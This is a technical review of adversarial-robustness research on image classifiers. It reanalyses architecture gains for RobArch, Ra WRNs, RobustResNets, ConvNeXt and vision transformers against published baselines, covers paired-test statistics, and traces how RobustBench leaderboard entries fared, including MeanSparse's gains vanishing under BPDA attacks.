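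The RobustResNet team's later runs of the same pair serve as a replication because they also used TRADES for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0002. The team measured a gain of 1.26 points, which is smaller than the original 1.63 but far larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations below 0.1). On CIFAR-100, the gain rose from 0.38 points in the original to 0.84. A second team has therefore confirmed that this layout helps under the plain recipe. They did not repeat the comparison under the recipe with extra photographs, where the gain had been smallest.

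### Ra networks and generated images

Peng and colleagues tested the Ra networks with Wang and colleagues' generated images. For the largest network, Ra WRN-70-16, the gain over the plain WRN fell from 1.94 points with SAT to 1.31 with a million generated images and 0.38 with 50 million.

The smaller Ra WRN-28-10 does not follow this pattern. It gained 3.51 points with SAT and only 0.31 with TRADES, but 3.45 with a million generated images. Ra WRN-34-12 gained more with generated images (2.88 points) than with SAT (2.43). A better recipe can therefore increase the benefit of an architectural change. SiLU may be one reason, since it also helped more with extra data in Gowal and colleagues' tests, and it beat ReLU only under the longer recipe in the RobustResNet study.

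But Peng and colleagues' baseline for the 3.45-point gain is unusually low. Their plain WRN-28-10 scored 61.66%. For the same network and number of generated images, with the same batch size and number of epochs, Wang and colleagues reported an average of 63.35% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Random variation between runs cannot explain a difference of 1.69 points. The other baselines with a million generated images are also below the published scores:

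| Network | Dataset | Generated images | Peng's baseline (%) | Ra version (%) | Reported gain | Wang's baseline (%) | Recomputed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1 million | 61.66 | 65.11 | 3.45 | 63.35 | 1.76 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 34.26 | 37.24 | 2.98 | 35.65 | 1.59 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1 million | 65.02 | 66.33 | 1.31 | 65.54 | 0.79 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 37.77 | 38.73 | 0.96 | 38.69 | 0.04 |
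| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 50 million | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 | 70.69 | 0.38 |

Against the published baselines, the gain for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 falls by about half, and the gain for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100 almost disappears.

The recomputed gains are not necessarily more accurate. If something in Peng and colleagues' training lowered every score, it would have lowered the Ra networks' scores too, and the comparison within their own experiments would be fairer. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also reports a lower score than Wang and colleagues, 63.03% against 64.27% for WRN-28-10 with TRADES, despite using the same number of generated images (20 million), batch size and epochs. The recipe may therefore depend on details that are easy to miss.

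A more specific explanation is that the two baselines may use different activation functions. Wang and colleagues' WRNs use SiLU, whereas Peng and colleagues describe ReLU as their default and count the switch to SiLU among the Ra changes. If Peng and colleagues' plain WRN-28-10 used ReLU, the reported 3.45-point gain includes the benefit of SiLU, and the recomputed 1.76-point gain is what the other changes add to a WRN that already uses it. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.13 points from SiLU, so it could account for most of the 1.69-point difference between the baselines.

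In either case, Ra WRN-28-10 is a counterexample to the idea that better recipes always erase architectural gains, because 1.76 points is still far more than the 0.31 it gained with plain TRADES. However, the SAT baseline also looks low. Peng and colleagues' WRN-28-10 scored 48.45% with SAT, while Gowal and colleagues' ten runs averaged 50.80%. Measured against that average, the Ra version's gain with SAT falls from 3.51 points to 1.16.

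The declining gains of Ra WRN-70-16 need a similar correction. The baseline for 50 million images is almost certainly Wang and colleagues' network, because its clean and robust accuracy exactly match their published result. The baseline for one million images is Peng and colleagues' own. With Wang and colleagues' networks as the baseline in both cases, the gain falls from 0.79 to 0.38 points, rather than from 1.31 to 0.38 as reported.

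### What 10,000 test images can show

A difference of 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 is 38 of the 10,000 test images. Whether it would hold up on new images depends on how often the two networks give different results for the same image.

Suppose first that someone had tested each network on its own random set of 10,000 images. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.45 points for each network here. The standard error of the difference would be

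$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7069 \times 0.2931 + 0.7107 \times 0.2893}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0064$$

or 0.64 points. A difference of 0.38 would then be well within the range of chance.

But both networks faced the same images. Many of these are easy for both or too hard for both, and they cannot affect the difference. Only two groups matter: the $b$ images that only the Ra network classifies correctly under attack, and the $c$ images that only the plain WRN does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

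$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here $b - c$ is 38. Peng and colleagues do not report $b$ and $c$ separately, but the effect of their total is easy to calculate:

| Images on which only one network succeeds | Standard error (points) | 0.38 points as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 4,128 (as if the results were unrelated) | 0.64 | 0.6 |

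By the usual standard of about two standard errors, the gain is distinguishable from chance only if the networks differ on fewer than about 375 images. The evidence is fairly strong if $b$ is 119 and $c$ is 81, for instance, but weak if they are 519 and 481, although the accuracies are the same in both cases. Anyone comparing two networks with a small gap in accuracy should therefore report the result for each image, or at least $b$ and $c$.

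Pairing the images does not account for variation between training runs. Each 50-million-image score comes from a single network, and retraining either one would give a slightly different score. The standard deviation between runs of WRN-28-10 was 0.12 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 0.25 in Gowal and colleagues' runs with extra photographs. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.17 to 0.35 points. Chance would rarely produce a gain of 0.38 if that figure were 0.17, but could easily do so if it were 0.35. Neither team measured this variation for WRN-70-16 with 50 million images.

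The difference between attacks adds to the doubt. Under PGD-20, Ra WRN-70-16 scores 75.28% and the plain network 73.89%, a lead of 1.39 points. More than two-thirds of that lead disappears under AutoAttack. With a million generated images, the lead was nearly the same under both attacks (1.27 and 1.31 points).

If scores vary by 0.25 points between runs, establishing a gain of 0.38 points would take about four training runs of each network. That means eight runs of a 267-million-parameter network, each lasting 2,000 epochs if they follow Wang and colleagues' recipe.

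## Whether the ImageNet design rules survive stronger training

The RobArch design rules come from networks trained with Fast-AT, which is quick but weak. In 2023 other groups used better recipes to train ConvNeXt, which breaks several of those rules, and it became more robust than RobArch at every size. The preference for a convolutional stem over a patch stem has held up best. The rules against inverted bottlenecks and removing activation layers may apply only to ResNet-50, or only to the training method used in the search.

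### Fast-AT as a screening test

Under Fast-AT, each candidate design got 15 epochs of training with one attack step per image. To choose how far that step could move a pixel value, Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with limits of 2.5/255, 5/255 and 7.5/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 at the usual test limit of 4/255 was 25.34%, 30.43% and 26.95%, respectively, so they used 5/255 for every design. These accuracies differ by up to five points, which is more than the gain from any single design change in the study, so a design that trains best at another limit could have looked much worse than it is.

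To check whether Fast-AT ranks designs in the same order as full adversarial training, they trained three networks both ways:

| Network | PGD-10 after Fast-AT (%) | PGD-10 after full training (%) | AutoAttack after full training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43 | 39.66 | 34.96 |
| RobArch-S before the last two changes | 36.61 | 45.67 | 41.44 |
| RobArch-S | 39.88 | 48.19 | 44.14 |

The three networks rank in the same order after Fast-AT and after full training, and the gains are similar (6.18 and 3.27 points after Fast-AT, 6.01 and 2.52 after full training). But three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so the orders would match by chance one time in six. The gaps are also much larger than most of the differences Peng and colleagues had to judge during the search.

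The two papers report both a Fast-AT score and a fully trained AutoAttack score for nine networks: five standard ResNets and WRNs, the three RobArch networks and the unfinished RobArch-S. In 34 of the 36 possible pairs, the network that scored higher after Fast-AT also scored higher against AutoAttack after full training. The two exceptions were the only pairs less than 1.75 points apart after Fast-AT. WRN-50-2 led ResNet-101 by 0.20 points after Fast-AT but trailed it by 1.64 against AutoAttack, and the unfinished RobArch-S led WRN-101-2 by 0.38 points but then trailed it by 0.56.

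Fast-AT is therefore a good guide to large differences between networks of this type, but it is unreliable for differences below half a point. These nine networks don't show how far to trust it for differences in between, and many of the RobArch decisions were based on differences of that size. For example, splitting convolutions into two groups added 0.61 points to the network with the new depths.

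### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast-AT can also fail completely. Its single step follows the gradient at one point, which works only if the loss keeps rising in that direction, and training can produce a network where it doesn't. Suppose that changing a pixel value by 2 levels raises the loss from 0.5 to 3, but changing it by 5 levels lowers it to 0.3. A single step of 5 levels passes the peak and finds a harmless image, so training doesn't correct the weakness. A PGD attack that moves one level at a time reaches the peak and stays there.

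When this happens across the whole network, the training loss suddenly drops and training accuracy jumps. The network typically has good accuracy on clean images but almost none under PGD. ResNet-50 failed this way with both the 5×5 stem convolution mentioned earlier and a 3×3 one. With the 3×3 stem, it reached 38.93% on clean images and 0.55% under PGD-10. ShuffleNet V2, a small network for mobile devices, reached 49.99% on clean images and 0.01% under attack.

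These collapses are poor evidence that smaller filters make a network fragile, although Peng and colleagues recommend a 7×7 stem, because stems with 2×2 and 4×4 patches trained normally in the same search and did slightly better than the original.

The limit they found on depth raises a similar doubt. They made the network steadily deeper and narrower at a fixed parameter count:

| Blocks per stage | Clean (%) | PGD-10 at 4/255 (%) | PGD-10 at 8/255 (%) |
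|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 13, 1 | 57.24 | 33.05 | 15.36 |
| 8, 12, 20, 2 | 57.74 | 33.15 | 14.87 |
| 10, 16, 26, 2 | 61.36 | 27.23 | 5.67 |
| 20, 32, 52, 4 | 55.76 | 31.31 | 13.03 |

The third network has a milder version of the same failure, with unusually high clean accuracy and a sharp drop under the stronger attack. The fourth network is twice as deep but does not fail this way, so depth alone cannot have caused the collapse. A second run of the third network might have gone differently.

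ConvNeXt-T also did badly in this screen, with 10.51% under PGD-10, but because it had barely learned to classify images, not because it had overfitted to the single step. Its clean accuracy was only 21.35%, and about half of its correct answers survived the attack, nearly the same share as for ResNet-50.

In the Ra paper, Peng and colleagues name data augmentation as a possible cause, in addition to the optimiser and the learning rate. Augmentation now seems unlikely, because Singh and colleagues later trained ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 50 epochs with random cropping as the only augmentation, and it reached 64.0% on clean images. The single attack step is not a sufficient explanation either, since another group trained the network successfully with one step and a gentler start. The remaining possible causes are the optimiser, the learning rate and the short schedule.

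### A stronger recipe for ConvNeXt

Singh and colleagues developed a recipe that starts adversarial training from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images, adds heavy augmentation, and extends training from 50 to 300 epochs. The augmentation consists of CutMix, random distortions (RandAugment), blended pairs of images (MixUp) and erased rectangles. They perturbed the training images with two steps of APGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

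They applied these steps in turn to ConvNeXt-T and to ViT-S, a small vision transformer, each with its usual patch stem and with a convolutional one. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patches (%) | ConvNeXt-T, convolutions (%) | ViT-S, patches (%) | ViT-S, convolutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, cropping only, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
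| Start from a clean-trained network | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Stronger training alone adds between 11.5 and 13.7 points to each network, more than the 9.18 points by which RobArch-S beats ResNet-50. As with architecture changes, the order of the steps matters. Heavy augmentation added about five points to ConvNeXt-T when training started from weights already trained on clean images, but training failed when Singh and colleagues used it from random weights.

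A stronger training attack explains little of the improvement. After 50 epochs with the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.4% using one attack step and 47.5% using two. At 300 epochs, adding a third step raised the result from 49.5% to 50.2%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found a large benefit from augmentation without the clean start. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, they added training techniques one at a time to Swin-S, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. RandAugment raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 48.7% to 49.7%, and MixUp raised it to 54.9%. Label smoothing and weight averaging together added only 0.7 points. Weight decay, which had been valuable on CIFAR-10, lowered accuracy at all three strengths they tried. They suggest that strong augmentation already prevents overfitting, so the extra penalty only makes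 learning harder.

Their results also suggest that starting from a network pretrained on clean images mostly saves training time. Swin-B reached 57.3% from random weights and 57.4% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection, but the pretrained network took about 100 epochs instead of the standard 300.

### ConvNeXt against RobArch's rules

Singh and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the published RobArch-S and RobArch-L. Their scores are within 0.02 points of the original ones, so there is little doubt about how robust the two networks are. The next table sets them beside ConvNeXts of similar size, with the RobArch-M score from its own paper:

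| Network | Parameters (M) | Computation (billion) | Adversarial epochs, attack steps | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S | 26 | 6.3 | 110, 3 | 44.12 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 4.5 | 300, 2 | 48.60 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29 | 4.6 | 300, 3 | 50.16 |
| RobArch-M | 46 | | | 46.26 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 8.7 | 50, 2 | 52.32 |
| ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 50 | 8.8 | 50, 2 | 52.42 |
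| RobArch-L | 104 | 25.7 | 100, 3 | 48.92 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 15.4 | 50, 2 | 54.34 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 | 16.0 | 250, 3 | 56.28 |

The best ConvNeXt leads by about six points at the two smaller sizes and by more than seven at the largest. The smallest ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem beats RobArch-L, which needs more than five times the computation.

Longer adversarial training cannot explain all of this. Singh and colleagues measure training compute by the number of passes through the network per image. Each epoch counts as one pass for each attack step plus one for the weight update. RobArch-S trained for 110 epochs of 4 passes, or 440 in total, while ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem reached 47.5% after 50 epochs of 3 passes, or 150. This count leaves out the ordinary training that produced ConvNeXt-T's starting weights, so the true totals are closer together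 than 440 and 150.

The two designs differ in almost every part that the RobArch search examined:

| Feature | RobArch-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Bottleneck, middle a quarter as wide as the ends | Inverted bottleneck, middle four times as wide |
| Spatial convolution | 3×3, two groups | 7×7, depthwise |
| Activations per block | Three (SiLU) | One (GELU) |
| Normalisation per block | Two batch normalisations | One layer normalisation |
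| Squeeze-and-excitation | Yes | No |
| Stem | Overlapping 7×7 convolution | Separate 4×4 patches |
| Blocks per stage | 5, 8, 13, 1 | 3, 3, 9, 3 |

The rule against inverted bottlenecks is now much weaker. ConvNeXt's depthwise convolutions avoid the narrow outer layers that hurt the inverted blocks in the RobArch search. They also use few parameters even with large filters. A 7×7 depthwise filter needs only 49 weights per channel, so the RobArch finding that large filters waste parameters does not apply to them.

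Removing ReLUs from ResNet-50 hurt robustness in the RobArch search, but that is a different change from adopting ConvNeXt's block, which has only one activation. That activation, a GELU, acts on the block's widest layer, which has four times as many channels as the block's output, and ResNet-50 has no such layer.

There was less conflict over normalisation to begin with, because the failure of instance normalisation in the RobArch search is weak evidence of how ConvNeXt's layer normalisation would perform. Instance normalisation obscures how strongly a feature is present in an image. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels at a position together, so a feature that is strong relative to the others stays strong.

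Singh and colleagues tested ConvNeXt as a whole and varied only its stem, so their results don't prove that inverted bottlenecks or single activations improve robustness. A ConvNeXt with three activations per block might be even more robust. But the results show that a network can break these rules and still be very robust, so the rules are not sound general advice.

ConvNeXt fits the preference for smooth activations, and at least its larger versions fit the rule about a small last stage. The last stage holds about 54% of ConvNeXt-T's parameters, close to ResNet-50's 59%. ConvNeXt-S adds 18 blocks, all in the third stage, which reduces that share to 31%, within the range recommended for the four robust families. Liu and colleagues point out that their most robust networks, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, also have far more blocks in the third stage than in the last.

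With the same 50-epoch recipe, going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.5% to 52.32% and roughly doubled the computation. ConvNeXt-B, which keeps the depths of ConvNeXt-S but widens every stage, added only two more points while increasing computation by another 77%. This matches the depth rule's prediction, although the second increase started from a stronger network and might have brought a smaller gain anyway.

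### The convolutional stem

The stem is the only RobArch rule that Singh and colleagues tested directly. They confirmed it, but the size of the gain depended on the model. A convolutional stem improved both ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S at every step of the recipe. The final gain was 4.1 points for ViT-S, whose original stem cuts the image into 16×16 patches, but only 0.9 for ConvNeXt-T, whose patches are 4×4. With equal training, the gains for ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B were negligible, at 0.10 and 0.04 points. InternImage, another recent convolutional network, already has a convolutional stem, and replacing it with a patch stem left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged at 47.0%.

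So patch size matters more than the choice between patches and overlapping filters. This agrees with the Ra experiments, in which gentler downsampling produced much of the benefit.

The stem has a much larger effect on accuracy under attacks that were not used in training. Singh and colleagues tested an $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Both allow large changes to a few pixels, which the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. With the convolutional stem, the accuracy of the fully trained ConvNeXt-T rose from 38.0% to 48.4% under the $\ell_2$ attack and from 14.9% to 24.5% under the $\ell_1$ attack.

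They then varied the stem of ConvNeXt-T, starting each time with random weights in the stem and clean-trained weights elsewhere:

| Stem | $\ell_\infty$ (%) | $\ell_2$ (%) | $\ell_1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 patches | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7×7, then 3×3, each halving the resolution | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5, then 3×3 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, then 3×3 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

The small filters that collapsed under Fast-AT trained well here. They barely changed accuracy under the attack used in training and gave the best results against the other two. When the whole network first had ordinary training, the last two stems performed nearly the same. RobArch-S, with its 7×7 stem, scored 39.88% under the $\ell_2$ attack, about the same as ConvNeXt-T with patches. The search may therefore have rejected a stem that would have made RobArch more robust to unfamiliar attacks, because of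 a training failure that had little to do with the stem itself. RobArch-L has four times as many parameters as RobArch-S but scored no better on this test, at 39.48%.

### Comparisons with matched training

RobArch and ConvNeXt differ in both design and training, so the gap between them does not show which matters more. Several studies make fairer comparisons, but each leaves some questions unanswered.

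In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with GELU and a transformer of similar size in similar ways. According to figures that Peng and colleagues list, the two reached 35.51% and 35.50% accuracy against AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues concluded that transformers have no advantage over ResNets once size and training match. But the tie did not extend to the $\ell_2$ test, where Singh and colleagues measured 18.16% for the ResNet and 41.40% for the transformer. Singh and colleagues also trained a transformer of the same design with their own recipe, and it reached 44.04% on the usual test. They did not train a ResNet with that recipe, so their study doesn't show whether the two would still tie.

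Debenedetti and colleagues (2022) designed a training recipe for XCiT, the transformer family that RobArch overtook on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues describe the recipe as light augmentation, large weight decay and an attack limit that grows gradually at the start of training. RobArch leads the three XCiTs by 2.36, 1.02 and 1.34 points at equal parameter counts. These leads overstate RobArch's advantage because it trained against three attack steps and XCiT against one, and an extra step improved ConvNeXt-T by about a point. RobArch-S and RobArch-L also need roughly a third more computation than their XCiT counterparts.

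The same recipe gave ConvNeXt-T 44.40%, about the same as RobArch-S at 44.12%. (The Ra paper lists 41.60% for ConvNeXt-T, evidently from a different training run.) This is probably the fairest comparison of the two designs in these studies, since neither network had a clean start or heavy augmentation. ConvNeXt-T used fewer attack steps and about 30% less computation than RobArch-S.

Liu and colleagues trained the widest range of networks. They used the same three-step PGD attack and 4/255 perturbation limit for ResNets, ConvNeXts and transformers, and kept the other settings close to those of ordinary training. ResNet-101 reached 42.2% accuracy against AutoAttack, and ConvNeXt-S, which is only slightly larger, reached 54.3%.

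These scores come from 1,000 images, which are easier than the 5,000 that RobustBench uses. Seven networks have scores on both sets, and their scores are 1.0 to 3.6 points higher on the smaller one. The 12-point gap between ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-S is still far too large to be explained by sampling error.

It is less clear whether the comparison measures architecture alone. Liu and colleagues consider some recent training techniques unsuitable for ResNets and did not test those techniques on them. Their ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, below the 36.9% they measured for a ResNet-50 released by another group in 2020. Their wide ResNet-50 scored 2.4 points below its 2020 counterpart. So their ResNets show no sign of the improvement that better training brought to ConvNeXt and Swin. Either ResNets cannot benefit from such training, or Liu and colleagues did not use a form of it that suits them.

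Peng and colleagues expected that a carefully designed recipe would make RobArch more robust. The size of any gain is unknown because neither Singh and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a RobArch network. ConvNeXt-T gained 4.2 points when it went from Debenedetti and colleagues' recipe to the 300-epoch one. RobArch-S would reach about 48.3% with the same gain, almost level with ConvNeXt-T's 48.60%, but would stay 4.5 points behind with no gain.

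Training ResNet-50, RobArch-S and ConvNeXt-T with both the older recipe and the newer one, six runs in total, would largely settle the question. The 50-epoch version of the newer recipe would be enough for a first answer, and its adversarial phase takes about a third as many passes per image as the original training of RobArch-S.

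## What became of the leaderboard entries

Two networks from the four families have led a RobustBench leaderboard. RobArch-L was first on ImageNet for about a month in early 2023, before transformers and ConvNeXts took the lead. Ra WRN-70-16 was first on CIFAR-10 from 2023 until mid-2024, when plain WRNs trained on more images took the lead.

| Network | Dataset | Published | Robust accuracy (%) | Best earlier entry (%) | Place in spring 2026 |
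|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R, weight averaging | CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 62.54 | WRN-70-16, 66.56 | 24th |
| A4 | CIFAR-10 | December 2022 | 65.79 | WRN-70-16, 66.56 | 14th |
| RobArch-L | ImageNet | January 2023 | 48.94 | XCiT-L12, 47.60 | 17th |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | August 2023 | 71.07 | WRN-70-16, 70.69 | 4th |

The CIFAR-10 rankings come from RobustBench in April 2026. The ImageNet ranking comes from the list of downloadable networks that Croce and colleagues maintain, which omits a few leaderboard entries.

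### WRN-34-R and A4 against older WRNs

WRN-34-R was never close to first place. A plain WRN-28-10 from October 2020, also trained with extra photographs and weight averaging, had already scored 62.76%, and it needs about a quarter of WRN-34-R's computation.

RobustResNet-A1 ranked seventh in December 2022 with 63.70%. It is no longer on the leaderboard, where its score would now rank 19th. The larger RobustResNet-A4 is listed with 65.79%, 0.08 points below the 65.87% that a plain WRN-70-16 reached with extra photographs in 2020. A4 had led the same WRN by 3.49 points under plain TRADES, so this is the largest loss of an architectural lead among the RobustResNet results. However, A4 has only 147 million parameters, compared with the WRN's 267 million. Different teams trained the two networks, so the comparison is not controlled.

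It is also not certain which A4 this is. The leaderboard lists it as "WideResNet-A4", and in the RobustResNet study a name like WRN-A1 means the new layout built from ordinary WRN blocks. If the entry follows that convention, it tests the scaling rule without the new block. The versions with and without that block have about the same number of parameters.

In February 2023, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 overtook A1 and A4 with 67.31%, using generated images and much longer training. Another group later reached 67.73% by changing the loss, also with a WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images. That 0.42-point gain is close to Ra WRN-70-16's 0.38-point gain over its plain counterpart.

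### How Ra WRN-70-16 lost first place

A plain WRN-94-16 displaced Ra WRN-70-16 with a score of 73.71%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) knew of the Ra design and its higher score but chose the ordinary WRN because it is "a widely-used architecture for this problem".

Their network is somewhat larger, with about 366 million parameters by the usual count, but the training changed more. The network processed 500 million images during training, five times as many as Ra WRN-70-16, and drew on 300 million different generated images instead of 50 million. The generated images were also slightly closer to real ones. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed to the 2.64-point lead over the Ra network.

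To decide how to spend their compute, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. For ideal generated images, one of them reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse images raise both $B$ and $E$. The team fitted the constants to WRNs of eight sizes.

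Training compute is close to $7822\,ND$ operations. That constant can be checked against WRN-70-16, which needs about 291 operations per parameter to classify an image, counting multiplications and additions separately. An ordinary training update costs about three times as much, and adversarial training with ten attack steps multiplies the cost by nine, which gives about 7,850. Minimising the loss at a fixed budget then gives

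$$N \propto \mathrm{compute}^{0.48}, \qquad D \propto \mathrm{compute}^{0.52}$$

With ten times the compute, one should use a network about three times as large and slightly more than three times as many images.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, and reached 71.59%. This network is third on the leaderboard, half a point above Ra WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the parameters. Another network, which they trained only on generated images, scored 71.7%.

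WRN-82-8 happens to be close to the shape the architecture studies recommend. It has 13 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 8, so by the RobustScaling measure depth makes up 0.62 of the sum of the two, compared with 0.41 for WRN-70-16 and a recommended 0.7. Its width-depth ratio is 14.8, just above the Ra range, while that of WRN-70-16 is 35. The scaling law specifies a size but no shape, and the team did not compare WRN-82-8 with a shallower network of equal size. Its success is therefore consistent with the advice to build deep, narrow networks but doesn't test it.

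The scaling results also weaken the case for using RobustResNets to save parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a WRN half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Anyone who wants a smaller network can therefore shrink a plain WRN and train it for longer.

Architecture may still matter, even though the formula has no term for it. A better design could have a lower $A$ or $E$, or a higher $\alpha$, which would make the loss fall faster as the network grows. If a design lowered only $A$, its advantage would shrink as networks grew, which might be part of the reason the Ra gains are smallest for WRN-70-16. Fitting the law to one of the robust families would show which of these constants, if any, differ. The compute formula would also need a new constant, because RobustResNet-A1 needs nearly twice as many operations per parameter as a WRN.

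Bartoldson and colleagues call for better architectures and more efficient training. They estimate that reaching human performance on this test with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network used. Their scaling law also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%.

Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. About seven of the 26 points still missing from the top score may therefore be impossible for any design to gain. This is a rough estimate, because the only human judges were three people from the same team.

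### MeanSparse and attacks stronger than AutoAttack

In June 2024, shortly before the WRN-94-16 took the lead, another group had reported a record of 72.08% by modifying the published Ra WRN-70-16. Their method, MeanSparse, requires no new adversarial training. It adds an operation at the activation functions that replaces feature values close to their average with the average. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.3, values of 1.9 and 2.2 both become 2, while 2.5 stays the same. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit but that contribute little to classification.

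The operation also hides information from the attack. Inside the threshold the output is constant, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack cannot tell which way to push. The usual countermeasure is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the network normally but substitutes a smoother operation when computing gradients. Evaluators combined BPDA with AutoAttack's APGD, and the reported gains disappeared:

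| Network | Dataset | Original (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.56 | 59.64 | 58.92 |

All four modified networks score lower than the originals. The Ra network loses the most, 2.13 points, and the others lose between 0.42 and 0.64. The original Ra network has no such operation to block AutoAttack's gradients, so this drop does not prove that it is less robust than its listed score suggests. A further check that takes little compute would be to test the original on the attacked images that fool the modified network.

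The original networks hold up much better under other attacks. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top WRN-70-16's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, adding a MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack lowered the scores of ten plain WRN entries, none by more than 0.06 points. No entry from the robust families has a result below its AutoAttack score, and the leaderboard does not flag any of them as potentially unreliable. This is weaker reassurance, since it may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack on them.

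By contrast, a WRN-70-16 with an added neural ODE block, which processes features by solving a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% robust accuracy when evaluators tested it on images made to fool the network it was based on. Components added at the end of training seem to deserve more suspicion than changes to depth, width or activation.

### ImageNet

The leaderboard lists RobArch-L's score under the model's later name, Ra WRN-101-2. In February 2023, a Swin-L from Liu and colleagues beat it by more than ten points, scoring 59.56%. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts followed, using the stronger training described earlier.

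All 16 networks now ranked above this entry are transformers, ConvNeXts or a combination of the two. It is still the most robust of the older ResNets and WRNs on the list, more than eight points ahead of a WRN-50-2 at 40.60%, partly because few groups have applied the newer recipes to ResNets.

The top of the ImageNet list has barely changed since. Its leader in May 2026 is another Swin-L, which uses a pretraining method called MIMIR and scores 59.68%. It classifies six more of the 5,000 test images correctly than Liu and colleagues' network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributes the recent records to larger models on ImageNet and to more data on CIFAR-10, which fits the changes at the top of both lists.

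### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

The highest CIFAR-10 score, 74.97%, is not on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports it for ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 2×2 pixels, though one table in the paper gives 74.94%. The higher figure is 1.26 points above WRN-94-16's score.

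Much of that score comes from training for 10,000 epochs. A better comparison for architecture uses their shorter runs, which match Wang and colleagues' and Peng and colleagues' in epochs, batch size and the set of 50 million generated images:

| Network | Parameters (M) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | 267 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
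| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 94.75 | 72.17 |

ViT-B/2 leads the Ra network by 0.24 points in robust accuracy with a third of the parameters. That lead is fragile because it depends on the weight given to the TRADES robustness term. Wu and colleagues tried five weights and reported the results on test images. With the weight of 5 that Wang and colleagues recommend for WRNs, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98%, just below the Ra network. Its gain of about one point in clean accuracy and its smaller size are more convincing. ViT-L/2 has a clearer robustness lead of 1.10 points, and training for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added another 2.8.

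Wu and colleagues call the Ra improvement "a mere 0.4%" and infer that further changes to WRNs are unlikely to help much. One large network trained with one recipe is too little evidence for that conclusion. The smaller Ra WRN-28-10 gained at least 1.76 points with a million generated images, even against Wang and colleagues' stronger baseline.

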